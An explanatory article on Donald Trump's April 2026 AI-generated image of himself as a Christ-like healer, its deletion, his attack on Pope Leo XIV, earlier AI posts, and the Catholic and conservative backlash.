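# Trump's AI-generated Jesus-like image and Pope Leo XIV's April 2026 warning about AI

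## Trump, Pope Leo XIV and AI images before April 2026

On 12 April 2026, US President Donald Trump posted an AI-generated image of himself as a robed, Jesus-like healer, shortly after attacking Pope Leo XIV on the same platform. He deleted it the next day amid accusations of blasphemy. On 17 April, Leo warned an audience at a Catholic university in Yaoundé, Cameroon, that life in simulated digital environments spreads "polarization, conflict, fear and violence". Some news reports presented the speech as an answer to Trump, and some commentators expected the quarrel to cost his Republican Party Catholic votes in the November midterms.

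Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. The 2026 midterms, held on 3 November, decided every House seat and about a third of Senate seats. Both parties compete for Catholic voters because they are numerous, do not vote as a bloc, and switch parties often enough to matter in a close race.

Leo, born Robert Prevost in Chicago, is the first pope from the United States. He spent much of his career as a missionary and bishop in Peru. The cardinals elected him on 8 May 2025, less than four months into Trump's second term, and Trump welcomed the choice as a great honour. Leo spoke about AI from his first week in office, but his dispute with Trump was first about migrants and then about war.

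### Trump's AI-generated posts

Truth Social is the social media platform of Trump's media company. He launched it in 2022, after Facebook and Twitter suspended his accounts following the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 (Mother Jones, 2026). By May 2026 he had 12.6 million followers there and was posting more than 19 times a day, according to a Financial Times analysis in The Irish Times (2026). Almost half of the posts contained pictures or video.

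Some of those pictures are AI-generated, meaning that a generative model produced them, usually from a written description. The New York Times (2025), in *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies and Rouse Supporters*, counted at least 62 AI-generated images or videos on the account between late 2022 and October 2025. Its reporters used detection software and their own inspection and left out doubtful cases, so the true figure is probably higher. The largest group, at least 21, showed Trump in flattering fantasies, for example as a king or a Nobel Peace Prize winner. At least 14 attacked opponents.

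Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 36 AI posts from Trump's second inauguration in January 2025 to late October. Of these, 21 glorified Trump or his administration and 12 degraded his opponents. The official White House account on X posted at least 14 more.

The Financial Times analysis found at least 75 AI posts by Trump between January and the third week of May 2026, with ten in the first three months, eight in April and 57 in May. Trump had been posting AI images for several years before the April image, but about three quarters of the posts in that count came after it.

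It is often unclear who makes these pictures and who posts them. Many come from elsewhere. Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) reports that reshared social media items were the largest category of Trump's posts in the first four months of 2026, at just under a quarter. Near the end of his first term, he mostly shared clips from Fox News, similar outlets or the White House itself, but now he can also draw on a large supply of amateur memes. His executive assistant, Natalie Harp, often brings him printed drafts of proposed messages. The Irish Times could not establish how much of the feed is his own work, and The New York Times had the same difficulty the year before.

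The uncertainty has helped Trump, who has several times denied responsibility for a picture on his own account. The jokey tone has helped him too. Katherine Ognyanova, a communication researcher at Rutgers University, told Tuquero that when reporters ask about such videos, "the President gets to say they were simply a joke, parody, or satire". Trump had given much the same answer in May 2025 about a picture of himself as pope.

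### The papal image

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Trump attended the funeral on 26 April. A few days later a reporter asked him who he wanted as the next pope. "I'd like to be pope," he replied. "That would be my No. 1 choice." He then said he had no preference, but spoke favorably of Cardinal Timothy Dolan, the archbishop of New York.

Trump posted the papal image on Truth Social without a caption late on Friday 2 May, according to the Catholic news agency OSV News (2025). The conclave, the closed meeting at which the cardinals elect a pope, was to begin the following Wednesday. The picture showed Trump in a white cassock and a mitre, the tall hat that bishops and popes wear, with a gold cross around his neck and his right index finger raised. Schenk (2025), in *President Trump Did Post An AI Image Of Himself Dressed As Pope*, also found it on Trump's Instagram account, dated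 3 May, and noted that the official White House account had reposted a screenshot. A detection tool called Hive gave the image a score of 99.9% for AI-generated content and identified OpenAI's 4o model as the probable source. Such detectors make mistakes, but Trump later conceded that "maybe it was AI".

The New York State Catholic Conference, which speaks for the state's bishops on public policy, objected on X the next day. "There is nothing clever or funny about this image, Mr. President," it wrote, adding that Catholics had just buried Francis and the cardinals were about to choose his successor. "Do not mock us." Its executive director, Dennis Poust, told OSV News that he did not think Trump was anti-Catholic. He considered the White House's repost the worse offence because it gave presidential backing to what might otherwise have passed for one man's crude joke. Bishop Thomas Paprocki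 of Springfield, Illinois, said Trump had mocked God, the Church and the papacy, and owed an apology.

Dolan's reaction was milder but harder for the White House to dismiss, because he was friendly with Trump, who had named him to a religious liberty commission that same week. Asked about the picture after a service in Rome on Sunday 4 May, he said he hoped Trump "didn't have anything to do with" it, and then, as GBH (2025) reported, "it wasn't good". He also called it a *brutta figura*, Italian for an embarrassing show, according to My Central Oregon's *Catholic community reacts to Trump's AI image of himself as the pope*. Bishop Robert Barron of Winona-Rochester, Minnesota, another member of the commission, thought the picture was "a bad joke" and sophomoric, but not a sign of contempt for the Church.

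Other Catholics defended it. Joshua Mercer of CatholicVote, a right-leaning advocacy group that had endorsed Trump in 2024, said that memes of famous people as pope had been circulating all week and that there was no need to assume Trump wanted to mock the papacy. Vice President JD Vance, a convert to Catholicism, wrote on X that he was generally fine with people telling jokes and "not fine with people starting stupid wars".

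Trump answered on Monday 5 May, at an Oval Office event about the National Football League draft. When a Fox News correspondent told him that some Catholics were unhappy, he said, "You mean they can't take a joke," then blamed the press and said, "The Catholics loved it." Scanlon's *Trump dismisses criticism of AI image showing him as pope* quotes his denial of responsibility, "That's not me that did it." Trump said that somebody else had made the picture and put it online, and that he had no idea where it came from. He added that his wife "thought it was cute".

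Trump's denial is plausible about who made the picture but much weaker about who published it. He insisted that he first saw the image on Sunday evening, yet it had appeared on Friday night on an account that, as PBS observed, he oversees himself. Both can be true only if someone else posts there without showing him first. He also didn't treat the post as a mistake, and he seems never to have deleted it. Raw Story's *Trump will be bolstered by 'over-the-top' praise for deleted Jesus picture* quotes the columnist Amanda Marcotte, who remarked in mid-April 2026, almost a year later, that "his Trump-as-pope picture is still up". Her remark was an aside, not an archive check, but many people were looking at his feed at the time.

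### The video of the Obamas

Trump had taken down other posts before the April image. In May 2024 his account removed a campaign video containing the phrase "unified reich" after about 15 hours, and his spokeswoman said a staffer had reposted it without noticing the words. In September 2025 he posted and then deleted an AI-generated news segment about "medbeds", imaginary beds said to cure every disease. A February 2026 case was the closest to the April image in time and in the size of the outcry.

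On the night of Thursday 5 February, Trump's account shared a 62-second video, nearly all of it about supposed tampering with voting machines in the 2020 election. Just before the end, the video briefly showed two primates in a jungle with the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama. Barrow and Boak (2026), in *Trump’s racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash*, traced the shot to an older meme video in which Trump is "King of the Jungle" and leading Democrats are animals.

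The White House at first defended the clip. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt called it an internet meme and told reporters to "stop the fake outrage". But Republicans were among the critics. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the only Black Republican in the Senate and the head of the party's Senate campaign arm for the midterms, called it "the most racist thing I've seen out of this White House" and asked Trump to remove it. Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi wanted an apology, and some Republicans in difficult re-election races also voiced concern.

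The White House deleted the post by noon on Friday, about 12 hours after it appeared. An official said "a White House staffer erroneously made the post", according to GMA Network's *White House defends, then deletes, racist Trump post depicting Obamas as apes*. That evening Trump said he had not watched the whole video, "didn't make a mistake" and would not apologise.

The explanation fit poorly with how Trump uses the account. He uses it to announce import taxes and threaten military action, and he often signs policy posts with his name or initials. Barrow and Boak asked the White House how it vets posts and how the public can tell when Trump himself is writing, but got no immediate reply.

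Trump's handling of the papal image and the February video of the Obamas suggests that he retreats when his own party objects. Bishops objected to the papal image, but the vice president and a friendly Catholic group defended it, and it stayed up. Republican senators demanded the removal of the video, and it came down within half a day. Two cases cannot prove this pattern, and most people would also consider the video far more offensive.

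### From immigration to the war with Iran

None of this involved Leo, who became pope six days after Trump posted the papal image. His disagreement with the administration grew slowly. By the end of 2025 he had criticised its treatment of undocumented migrants, on which the US bishops also disagreed with Trump. In January 2026, days after US forces intervened in Venezuela, he complained that a diplomacy of dialogue was giving way to "a diplomacy based on force". Salon (2026) describes his criticism of Trump over deportations and war as only "sometimes" explicit, and much of the later argument about what Leo meant arose from that reticence.

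The United States and Israel launched their war on Iran on 28 February. Leo was at first reluctant to condemn it publicly and made only muted appeals for dialogue, according to the Associated Press' *Pope Leo XIV denounces the 'delusion of omnipotence'* (2026). His tone sharpened on Palm Sunday, 29 March, when he said that God does not listen to the prayers of those who wage war. The political dispute was also religious, since US officials, above all Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, had invoked their Christian faith to present the United States as a Christian nation fighting to vanquish its enemies.

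According to Catholic News Service's *Pope at Easter* (2026), Leo used Easter, on 5 April, to appeal to those in power to end conflicts through dialogue, and he invited everyone to a prayer vigil for peace in St Peter's Basilica on 11 April. He announced the vigil two days before Trump made the threat that brought the two men into open conflict.

"A whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again," Trump wrote on Truth Social on Tuesday 7 April. "I don't want that to happen, but it probably will." Reuters (2026) described the post as a further demand that Iran make a deal by that day's deadline or face a massive attack on civilian infrastructure. Trump wanted Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the Gulf's oil. Sherman (2026), in *Supporting Iranians, then threatening to end civilization*, noted that Trump posted this 12 hours before the deadline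 and ended with "God Bless the Great People of Iran!"

Leo replied within hours, speaking to journalists outside the papal residence at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. The threat "against the entire people of Iran" was "truly unacceptable", he said, in what Dikmen (2026) called an unusual appeal. America (2026), a Jesuit magazine, printed more of his remarks. He said that the threat raised questions of international law but that the moral question was larger, and that attacks on civilian infrastructure were illegal. He spoke of a war "which many people have said is an unjust war", using a term from Catholic teaching on when force is permissible but attributing the judgment to others. He also asked citizens of the countries involved to contact "political leaders, congressmen" and tell them to work for peace.

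Leo did not name Trump or any other US leader, but his target was fairly clear because there was only one such threat that day and "congressmen" refers to American legislators. He was asking American voters, among others, to lobby their representatives against the president's war, seven months before an election.

Less than two hours before the deadline, the two sides reached a ceasefire mediated by Pakistan (Michigan Public, 2026). Trump agreed to suspend the bombing for two weeks if Iran reopened the strait. Iran's Supreme National Security Council accepted but stressed that "this does not signify the termination of the war" (Fortune, 2026). American and Iranian negotiators met face to face in Pakistan on Saturday 11 April, the day of the vigil.

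There Leo used his strongest language so far. In the Holy See Press Office's full text, *Prayer of the Holy Rosary to invoke the gift of Peace* (2026), he presents prayer as a defence against a "delusion of omnipotence" that is "becoming increasingly unpredictable and aggressive". He lamented that people were dragging God's name into "discourses of death". He called on national leaders to stop and sit at the table of dialogue instead of the one "where rearmament is planned". He said the Church would keep rejecting the logic of war, even where this "may lead to misunderstanding and scorn".

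Leo again named neither Trump nor the United States, but the Associated Press judged that his tone and message appeared directed at Trump and US officials, who had boasted of American military strength and justified the war in religious terms. That inference is reasonable but weaker than the one about 7 April, when Leo was answering a specific threat made that day. At the vigil he spoke in general terms, quoted earlier popes on other wars, and addressed the leaders of nations as a group.

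The day before Trump posted the April image of himself as a Christ-like healer, Leo spoke of people who turn "themselves and their own power into a mute, blind and deaf idol", and cried, "Enough of the idolatry of self and money!" His words therefore cannot have been a comment on the image, though someone reading them afterwards could easily take them as one.

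## The post of 12 April 2026 and its deletion

### The attack on Leo

Trump spent the weekend of the vigil in South Florida and flew back to Washington on the evening of Sunday 12 April. Fortune (2026) reported that he posted his attack on Leo during the flight. The television programme *60 Minutes* may have been a more immediate trigger than the vigil. Hyperallergic's *Trump Plays Christ and Gets the Wound Wrong* reports that he posted about an hour after the programme aired a segment on opposition by Leo and American Catholic church leaders to the war and Trump's immigration policies.

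Fox 29's *Trump blasts Pope Leo XIV on Truth Social* (2026) reproduces the full post, which begins, "Pope Leo is WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy." Trump complained that Leo talked about "fear" of the Trump administration but not about the fear in churches during the COVID-19 pandemic, when, he wrote, the authorities were arresting priests and ministers for holding services. He objected to Leo's criticism of the US intervention in Venezuela and to his meeting with Barack Obama's former adviser David Axelrod, whom he called "a LOSER from the Left". He preferred Leo's brother Louis, whom he described as "all MAGA", a supporter of Trump's Make America Great Again movement. He concluded that Leo should focus on being "a Great Pope, not a Politician".

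One of Trump's charges was false. He wrote that he did not want a pope who "thinks it's OK for Iran to have a Nuclear Weapon". PolitiFact (2026) rated this "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating. Leo has spoken against nuclear weapons, and the Holy See, which represents the pope in diplomacy, ratified the UN treaty prohibiting them in 2017. Trump seems to have equated Leo's opposition to the war on Iran with accepting an Iranian bomb.

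Trump also claimed credit for Leo's election, writing, "If I wasn't in the White House, Leo wouldn't be in the Vatican." He wrote that Leo "wasn't on any list to be Pope" and that the Church chose him only because an American seemed the best way to deal with Trump. Cardinals vote in secret, so outsiders can't check this, and the only evidence Trump offered was that Leo's election had been a surprise.

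Trump repeated his attack on the pope as soon as he landed. A note in the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters at Joint Base Andrews, Maryland* (2026) gives the time as 9:08 p.m. (all times here are US Eastern). The transcript in Senate Democrats' *Donald Trump Speaks to Reporters After Air Force One Arrival, 4.12.26* (2026) is mostly about Iran and contains no questions about an image. Negotiators had met for 21 hours without reaching a deal, and Trump announced that a naval blockade would begin at ten the next morning. Then a reporter asked why he had attacked the pope on Truth Social. "He likes crime, I guess," Trump replied. "I'm not a big fan of Pope Leo."

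### When the image appeared and disappeared

Trump posted the April image later that evening, in what Stoddart's *Trump takes down image from his social media platform* (2026) called a flurry of posts. News outlets reported very different gaps between the attack and the image. Hyperallergic reported "a couple of minutes", while an OSV News photo caption in Scanlon's *Will President Donald Trump's criticism of Pope Leo XIV have electoral implications?* gave 46 minutes. Budimlich wrote "barely two hours" in *Donald Trump posts AI generated image of himself as Jesus Christ*. Axios' *Trump discussed "Jesus" meme with Bill Pulte before posting it, sources say* and an Associated Press story carried by the Mississippi Free Press both gave the gap as "hours".

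Reporters at the airbase already knew about the attack, so Trump must have posted it before 9:08 p.m. The image was therefore online by 9:54 p.m. if the gap between the two posts was 46 minutes, or by about 11:08 p.m. if it was two hours.

James (2026), in *Trump Deletes Post Depicting Himself as Jesus Amid Heavy MAGA Backlash*, reported that the picture disappeared after 11 a.m. on Monday. The story is time-stamped 11:41 a.m., so the post came down between those two times. The Washington Examiner's *Trump deletes photo depicting himself as Jesus after backlash* (2026) followed at 11:56 a.m.

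Stoddart, reporting for ABC News, wrote that the image was up for roughly 13 hours. Counting back from the deletion, that puts the post between 10:00 and 10:41 p.m. The 46-minute figure implies that the image was up for at least 13 hours and six minutes, which is consistent with that rough estimate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote "more than 12 hours", which is also consistent with it.

The image probably went up at around ten o'clock and stayed up for about 13 hours. The most precise figure for the gap between the two posts is 46 minutes, which fits the other times reasonably well, while "hours" looks like loose wording. But the caption does not give the posts' clock times, so the exact gap is uncertain.

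The date made the image more provocative. Axios pointed out that 12 April was Easter Sunday for Eastern Orthodox Christians. A week earlier, on the Catholic and Protestant Easter, Trump had posted a vulgar threat to destroy Iran's infrastructure, ending it with "Praise be to Allah."

### What the picture shows

In the image, Trump stands over a man in a hospital bed and rests his right hand on the man's forehead. He wears white and red, which Hyperallergic described as a flowing white mantle with a red robe and The Washington Times (2026) as a white robe with a red sash. Bright light comes from his left hand. The Washington Times described it as a glowing orb he was holding, while Camino Gonzalez (2026), in *Trump posts and then deletes Jesus-like AI image of himself*, saw light in both hands.

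Four people look on. One is an older man in a dark cap, presumably a veteran. Another man wears camouflage, although James thought his clothes looked like an immigration officer's uniform. One woman folds her hands in prayer, and another wears a blue surgical cap and a stethoscope.

The background contains a large waving American flag, eagles, fighter jets, fireworks, the Statue of Liberty and the Lincoln Memorial. Several figures float in the bright clouds above Trump's head. The Washington Times described them as soldiers rising towards heaven, and Camino Gonzalez thought they resembled holy warriors.

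Much of this comes from Christian art. In the Gospels Jesus often heals sick people by touching them, and The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that critics compared the image to religious paintings of such scenes. Hyperallergic, an art magazine, called the image a parody of the Divine Physician, a centuries-old Catholic image of Christ as a healer. Camino Gonzalez associated the gesture with faith healing, a practice in modern America in which a preacher lays hands on a sick person and prays for a cure. The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that the robe resembles clothing from Jesus' time.

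The imitation is loose. Hyperallergic's critic objected that the light should come from the wound in Jesus' side, not his hand. Some devotional pictures do show this, but it is an odd standard for a healing scene, since Jesus received the wound at his crucifixion. In the Washington Post column *Trump's Christlike image is filled with sloppy symbolism*, Kennicott (2026) was more careful about whom the figure represents, writing that Trump was posing as a saintly figure, "perhaps Jesus himself".

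The bed, surgical cap and stethoscope in the picture suggest a hospital, but the stethoscope belongs to the woman, and Trump has no medical clothing or equipment. The Philadelphia Inquirer saw no reference to the Red Cross in the picture, and Christian Today's *Trump deletes Christ-like AI image after backlash* reports that there was a nurse but no indication of a Red Cross worker.

### Nick Adams's version and the horned figure

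The image was at least two months old when Trump posted it. In a fact check for Lead Stories, *President Trump DID Share A Depiction Of Himself As A Christ-Like Healer*, Payne (2026) confirmed that Trump's post was genuine and matched the picture to one that Nick Adams posted on X on 4 February. Adams is a pro-Trump influencer whom the Washington Examiner identified as special presidential envoy for "American tourism, exceptionalism, and values".

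Adams wrote in his caption that America had been sick for a long time and that "President Trump is healing this nation." The man in the bed therefore stands for the country, and Trump is its miraculous healer. Some people objected even then, according to Mediaite's *Trump Post of Himself as 'Jesus' Includes Strange Horned Creature*, and Axios reported that Adams has since deleted his post. It is not clear whether Adams generated the picture himself or found it, or whether Trump ever saw the caption.

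Trump's version differs from Adams's in at least two places. One of the figures in the sky appeared to be a soldier in the February version, but a winged figure with three points on its head replaced it in April. An X user put the two versions side by side, and others soon began looking for differences too. Payne and the Washington Examiner both compared the points to the crown of the Statue of Liberty. Mediaite and Axios described them as horns, and Sonny Bunch, the culture editor of The Bulwark, a news and opinion site, wrote of "demons".

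A smaller difference is in the older man's cap, which originally had the word "Veteran" on it but has jumbled letters in Trump's version. Mediaite took this and other distorted details as a sign that someone had run the picture through AI again.

That would also offer an innocent explanation for the horns. Generative models often redraw an entire picture when asked to edit or sharpen it, including parts the person wanted to keep. Small lettering and distant figures are distorted most. The model may have turned the soldier into a winged creature without being asked to, and it may have copied the crown from the statue elsewhere in the scene. Someone may instead have asked for an angel, or for a demon as a prank. The finished picture is not enough to determine which happened.

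Art experts whom Axios consulted but did not name "cautioned against reading too much into AI slop", a dismissive term for low-quality AI-generated material. Their caution makes sense for the winged figure, which may be an accident, but less for the robe, the glowing hand and the touch on the forehead. Those are the subject of the picture, and anyone deciding whether to post it would have seen them at once.

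Nobody has publicly established who altered the image. Mediaite could not determine where or when Trump got it, or whether someone on his staff had altered it.

### Bill Pulte and the route to Trump

Axios partly answered the question of where Trump got the image, naming Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the large government-backed mortgage companies. Pulte is a member of Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in Palm Beach and is often around him there and at the White House.

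The account comes from two anonymous advisers who had spoken to Trump about the image. They said Pulte and Trump spent time together in South Florida that weekend, and that at some point Pulte brought the picture to Trump's attention. Axios could not establish whether Pulte sent it to Trump or showed it to him on his phone. "Everyone thought it was a joke," one of the advisers said. A third adviser, who is friendly with Pulte, denied that Pulte had provided the picture. Pulte and the White House declined to comment.

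Two sources against one is not strong evidence when all three are anonymous. Axios did not report that either of the two advisers had been in the room, and they may have been repeating what Trump told them. The third adviser had a friend to protect, but colleagues who disliked Pulte might have been glad to see him blamed. By Axios' account, he often irritated other members of the administration, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly threatened to punch him the year before.

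Even if the two advisers are right, their account covers only the last step. They did not accuse Pulte of making or altering the image, and it remains unclear how he would have obtained it. Their account matters for Trump's own explanation because, if true, it means he discussed the image with at least one other person before posting it.

### "Me as a doctor"

The blockade of Iran began at ten on Monday morning, as Trump had announced, and the image was deleted about an hour later. At 12:38 p.m. Trump walked onto the West Wing Colonnade to meet Sharon Simmons, a delivery driver from Arkansas who had brought him two bags of McDonald's. "This doesn't look staged, does it?" he asked. The event was meant to promote his tax cuts, including one on tips.

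He then invited questions, and the first was whether he had posted the picture of himself as Jesus Christ. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Receiving a DoorDash Order and an Exchange With Reporters* (2026), he answered, "I did post it, and I thought it was me as a doctor". He added that it had to do with the Red Cross and that "only the fake news could come up with that one". He said the picture was meant to show him making people better, "and I do make people better". As an example, he mentioned the $11,000 that Simmons said she had saved in tax, which he thought would help during her husband's cancer treatment.

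The transcripts differ on what Trump said about the Red Cross. In the official version he said, "There's a Red Cross worker there," which would mean one of the onlookers. Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters After Getting McDonald's DoorDash, 4.13.26* (2026) has "as a Red cross worker there", and several newspapers printed something similar, so he may have meant himself. Neither version fits the picture. Trump may have taken the woman with the stethoscope for a Red Cross worker, but nothing in the image connects her with the organisation.

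A reporter also asked whether Trump would apologise to Leo, as Bishop Barron had urged. "There's nothing to apologize for," Trump said. "He's wrong." Trump did not apologise for the image either.

Trump said plainly that he had posted the picture himself, and disputed only what it showed. He had been less forthcoming about who had posted the papal image and the video of the Obamas.

His explanation is possible, but it requires him to have missed the robe and the glowing hand, the most prominent things in the picture. Someone glancing at it on a phone might notice a hospital bed, a nurse and a patient and think of a doctor. If Axios' sources are right, though, he did more than glance at it.

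Some of Trump's own supporters had seen Jesus in the picture and called it blasphemous before he attributed the comparison to the "fake news". Similar comparisons also predated the image. Camino Gonzalez recalled that during Trump's fraud trial in 2023, he posted a supporter's sketch of him sitting next to Jesus in the courtroom. At a White House Easter lunch shortly before the April image, his spiritual adviser, the televangelist Paula White-Cain, told him that he had been "betrayed and arrested and falsely accused", which she said was a familiar pattern from the life of Christ.

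Trump told the reporters that he had "just heard about" the religious reading of the picture. By then the post had been gone for about an hour or more. If he took it down because of the complaints, he had known about them for at least that long. He may not have deleted it personally. Fortune reported that he gave no details of how the post was deleted, and Camino Gonzalez reported that he gave no reason for deleting it.

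That evening, Vice President Vance gave a reason for the deletion that did not match what Trump had said. "I think the president was posting a joke," he said in a Fox News interview that Stoddart quoted. Vance said Trump had taken the post down because he recognised that many people "weren't understanding his humor".

Vance was giving his own opinion and did not claim that Trump had told him this. Still, his account agrees with that of the adviser who told Axios that everyone thought the picture was a joke, and with Trump's earlier dismissal of complaints about the papal image. It is hard to reconcile with the doctor explanation, because the obvious joke is that Trump appears as Christ, and he could not have been making that joke if he thought the picture showed a doctor.

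## The backlash and the defences

Trump posted the attack on Leo and the April image so close together that many journalists described a single backlash against both. The posts appear to have gone up 46 minutes apart. Crosswalk's *5 Christian Figures React to Trump Post that Sparked Jesus Comparisons* (2026) reproduces a copy of the image post, timed 9:49 p.m., from an X account that republishes Trump's messages. Hale (2026), in *Vance Defends Trump's Mockery of Christ After Warning of the Golden Calf*, prints a screenshot of the attack timed 6:03 p.m. and says the image followed 46 minutes later. The two times fit that gap if the screenshot came from a device on Pacific time, three hours behind Washington, which would put the attack at 9:03 p.m. in Washington, shortly before Trump spoke to reporters at the airbase.

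Some critics said the image was blasphemous because it put Trump in the place of Christ, while others said the attack insulted the pope and, through him, Catholics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump post appearing to depict him as Jesus removed amid backlash* (2026) reported that some evangelicals and conservative Catholics who almost always support Trump quickly condemned the image but had not done the same for the attack. The best-known statements by Catholic bishops, however, were about the attack.

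### Why critics called the image blasphemous

Blasphemy is speech or action that shows irreverence for God or for sacred people and things. According to Kaur's *Did Donald Trump just commit 'blasphemy'?*, the word comes from the Greek *blasphēmia*, which also covered ordinary slander. Kim Haines-Eitzen, a scholar of early Christianity at Cornell University, told Kaur that as Christians began to equate Jesus with God, the offence came to include words or actions that denigrated Christ. Leviticus prescribes death for blasphemy, and Jesus faced the charge before his execution.

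That charge helps to explain the objection to the image. In the Gospels, Jesus' accusers think he is a man claiming to be God. Christians reject the accusation because they believe he was God, but they cannot say the same of a president. Giving divine features to a mortal is therefore a standard form of blasphemy, and the April image gives Trump several, above all the power to heal by touch. Christians read the healings in the Gospels as signs of Jesus' divine authority, so showing a living politician with the same power seems to claim that authority for him.

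Jim Wallis, who directs a centre on faith and justice at Georgetown University, told Kaur that the warplanes in the background dishonoured Jesus' teaching that "blessed are the peacemakers" and his concern for "the least of these", meaning the poor and the vulnerable.

Theologians disagreed about how much Trump's intentions mattered, and so about how far his claim that he saw a doctor in the picture could excuse him. Dennis Doyle, a Catholic theologian at the University of Dayton, thought the post was technically blasphemy but would not call Trump a blasphemer, since only God could judge that. Doug Wilson, a Protestant pastor with links to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, reached a similar view. In a statement in Christian Today's *Christian reactions to Trump's AI 'Jesus' image*, Wilson said that even if Trump was telling the truth, this was "accidental blasphemy, not high blasphemy". He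 also rejected Trump's claim that the press had invented the comparison with Jesus, because the picture "hit pretty much everybody the same way".

Two scholars at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, which belongs to the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, were less forgiving. Denny Burk wrote that Trump's intentions did not really matter. He suspected Trump thought the picture was funny and a jab at the pope, and asked why any Christian would think this justified blasphemy. Albert Mohler, the seminary's president, at first criticised only Trump's lack of control on social media. After listeners complained that he had avoided the word "blasphemy", he told them on 17 April that "whether it was intended or not, it was blasphemous".

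On any of these views, the doctor explanation could reduce Trump's guilt but could not make the picture acceptable.

### Conservative critics

Many of the people who called the image blasphemous were Trump's allies. Megan Basham, a conservative Protestant writer, called it "OUTRAGEOUS blasphemy" and wondered whether Trump was trying to be funny or was "under the influence of some substance". She told him to take the image down immediately and ask forgiveness from the American people and then from God.

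Riley Gaines, a former college swimmer who campaigns against transgender athletes in women's sport, had spoken at Trump's rallies and recently been a guest at the White House. She wrote that she could not understand why he would post the picture, and asked, "Does he actually think this?" She added that "a little humility would serve him well" and "God shall not be mocked", an allusion to Paul's letter to the Galatians.

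Brilyn Hollyhand, a young Republican commentator, called Trump's post "gross blasphemy". "Faith is not a prop," he wrote, in a post that the Washington Examiner quoted. In a video that night, he said that comparing yourself to Jesus "even jokingly" undermined values that many conservatives share, according to Axios' *Christians condemn Trump post depicting him as Jesus-like figure*. The next day, Vance went on television and defended Trump's post as a joke.

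Several critics worked or wrote for The Daily Wire, a conservative media company that usually supports Trump. Isabel Brown, a Catholic podcaster there, called the post "disgusting and unacceptable". Her colleague Michael Knowles, also a Catholic, was gentler. He thought Trump had meant to tease people and present himself as healing the country, but he still found the sacrilege "inescapable". He wrote that deleting the post would help Trump "both spiritually and politically". Beliefnet, a religion website, reported that comments under the post on Trump's account also called it blasphemy.

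Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman from Georgia, went further. "It's more than blasphemy," she wrote. "It's an Antichrist spirit." Her criticism was less surprising than that of Basham or Gaines because she had broken with Trump months earlier. On CNN the next day, she also rejected his explanation, pointing out that he was not a doctor and that the picture showed him in a robe, according to Mediaite's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Shreds Trump for 'Blasphemy,' Says 'I Was Very Offended'*.

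In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver who opposes Christ, and many evangelicals expect him to appear as a powerful political leader before the end of the world. The New Testament also describes a "spirit of antichrist" already at work among people who deny Christ. Greene's phrase is closer to this second idea and does not identify Trump as the Antichrist. The conservative author Rod Dreher similarly wrote that Trump was "radiating the spirit of Antichrist", according to AlterNet's *'Radiating the spirit of Antichrist'* (2026). The Christian influencer Mandy Arthur was more literal, telling God in a post that appears in SBS News' *From Jesus imagery to a 'holy war'* that "we might have made a mistake and accidentally elected the Antichrist".

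Greene also pointed out that Trump had posted the image on Orthodox Easter. At 9:49 p.m. it was still Sunday in Washington, though already Monday morning in Greece and Russia. Nobody has produced evidence that Trump chose the date or knew of it, and the picture had been circulating since February. But to believers who noticed, he had put himself in Christ's place on the day they celebrated the resurrection.

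Some conservatives blamed the people around Trump. Allie Beth Stuckey, an evangelical podcaster, wrote that this is "what happens when Paula White is your personal pastor", referring to the adviser who had compared Trump's legal troubles to Christ's suffering. Erick Erickson, a conservative radio host, criticised Trump's religious advisers on CNN on 16 April, according to Raw Story's *'They don't care if he goes to hell!'*. In his newsletter, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's religious pals are 'happy for him to be damned'*, he wrote that people who kept excusing such posts were creating a "permission structure for him to do it again and again". He thought they were endangering both Trump's soul and the political agenda they shared with Erickson.

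Criticism also came from outside the American right. Paul Erickson, a Lutheran bishop in Milwaukee, told Axios that the image was an example of Christian nationalism, which he said "confuses the kingdom of God with a particular government".

Few of these critics withdrew their support for Trump, and commentators with large audiences are not a representative sample of his voters. David Brody, an analyst at the Christian Broadcasting Network, told Trump in capital letters to take the picture down, but credited him with "defending Judeo-Christian values". The Western Journal's *Trump Deletes Allegedly 'Blasphemous' Image, Explains His Intent* quotes Brody as writing that a supporter could "back the mission AND reject this simultaneously". An administration official, speaking anonymously to The Philadelphia Inquirer, called the image "sacrilegious at best" and expected the anger to pass within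 days, as it often had before.

### The insult to the pope

The US bishops' conference responded to the attack on Leo that same Sunday. Its president, Archbishop Paul Coakley, said he was "disheartened" that Trump had written such disparaging words. He also contradicted Trump's main complaint, that Leo was behaving like a politician, saying, "Pope Leo is not his rival; nor is the Pope a politician" (Bove, 2026, *U.S. Catholic leaders criticize Trump for 'disparaging words' about the pope*).

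Bishop Robert Barron called the remarks "entirely inappropriate and disrespectful" and said that Trump owed the pope an apology. His criticism was harder for Trump to dismiss as partisan because Barron was generally friendly to him and sat on his Religious Liberty Commission. The commission was holding a scheduled meeting on Monday morning when the image disappeared from Trump's account, and Barron and Cardinal Dolan were both listed as participants. Hale reported that Cardinal Joseph Tobin of Newark said Trump's words showed a "grave misunderstanding" of the pope's role.

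Some bishops also defended what Leo had said about the war. Archbishop Gregory Hartmayer of Atlanta repeated his call to lay down weapons and choose dialogue. On Wednesday 15 April Bishop James Massa, who chaired a committee of the bishops' conference, wrote that under Catholic doctrine a country fights a just war only if it acts "in self-defense, once all peace efforts have failed". Hegseth and other officials had been using the language of just war to promote the campaign against Iran. In the *60 Minutes* segment that aired before Trump's attack, Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington had already called the campaign "a war of choice" that failed the Catholic test.

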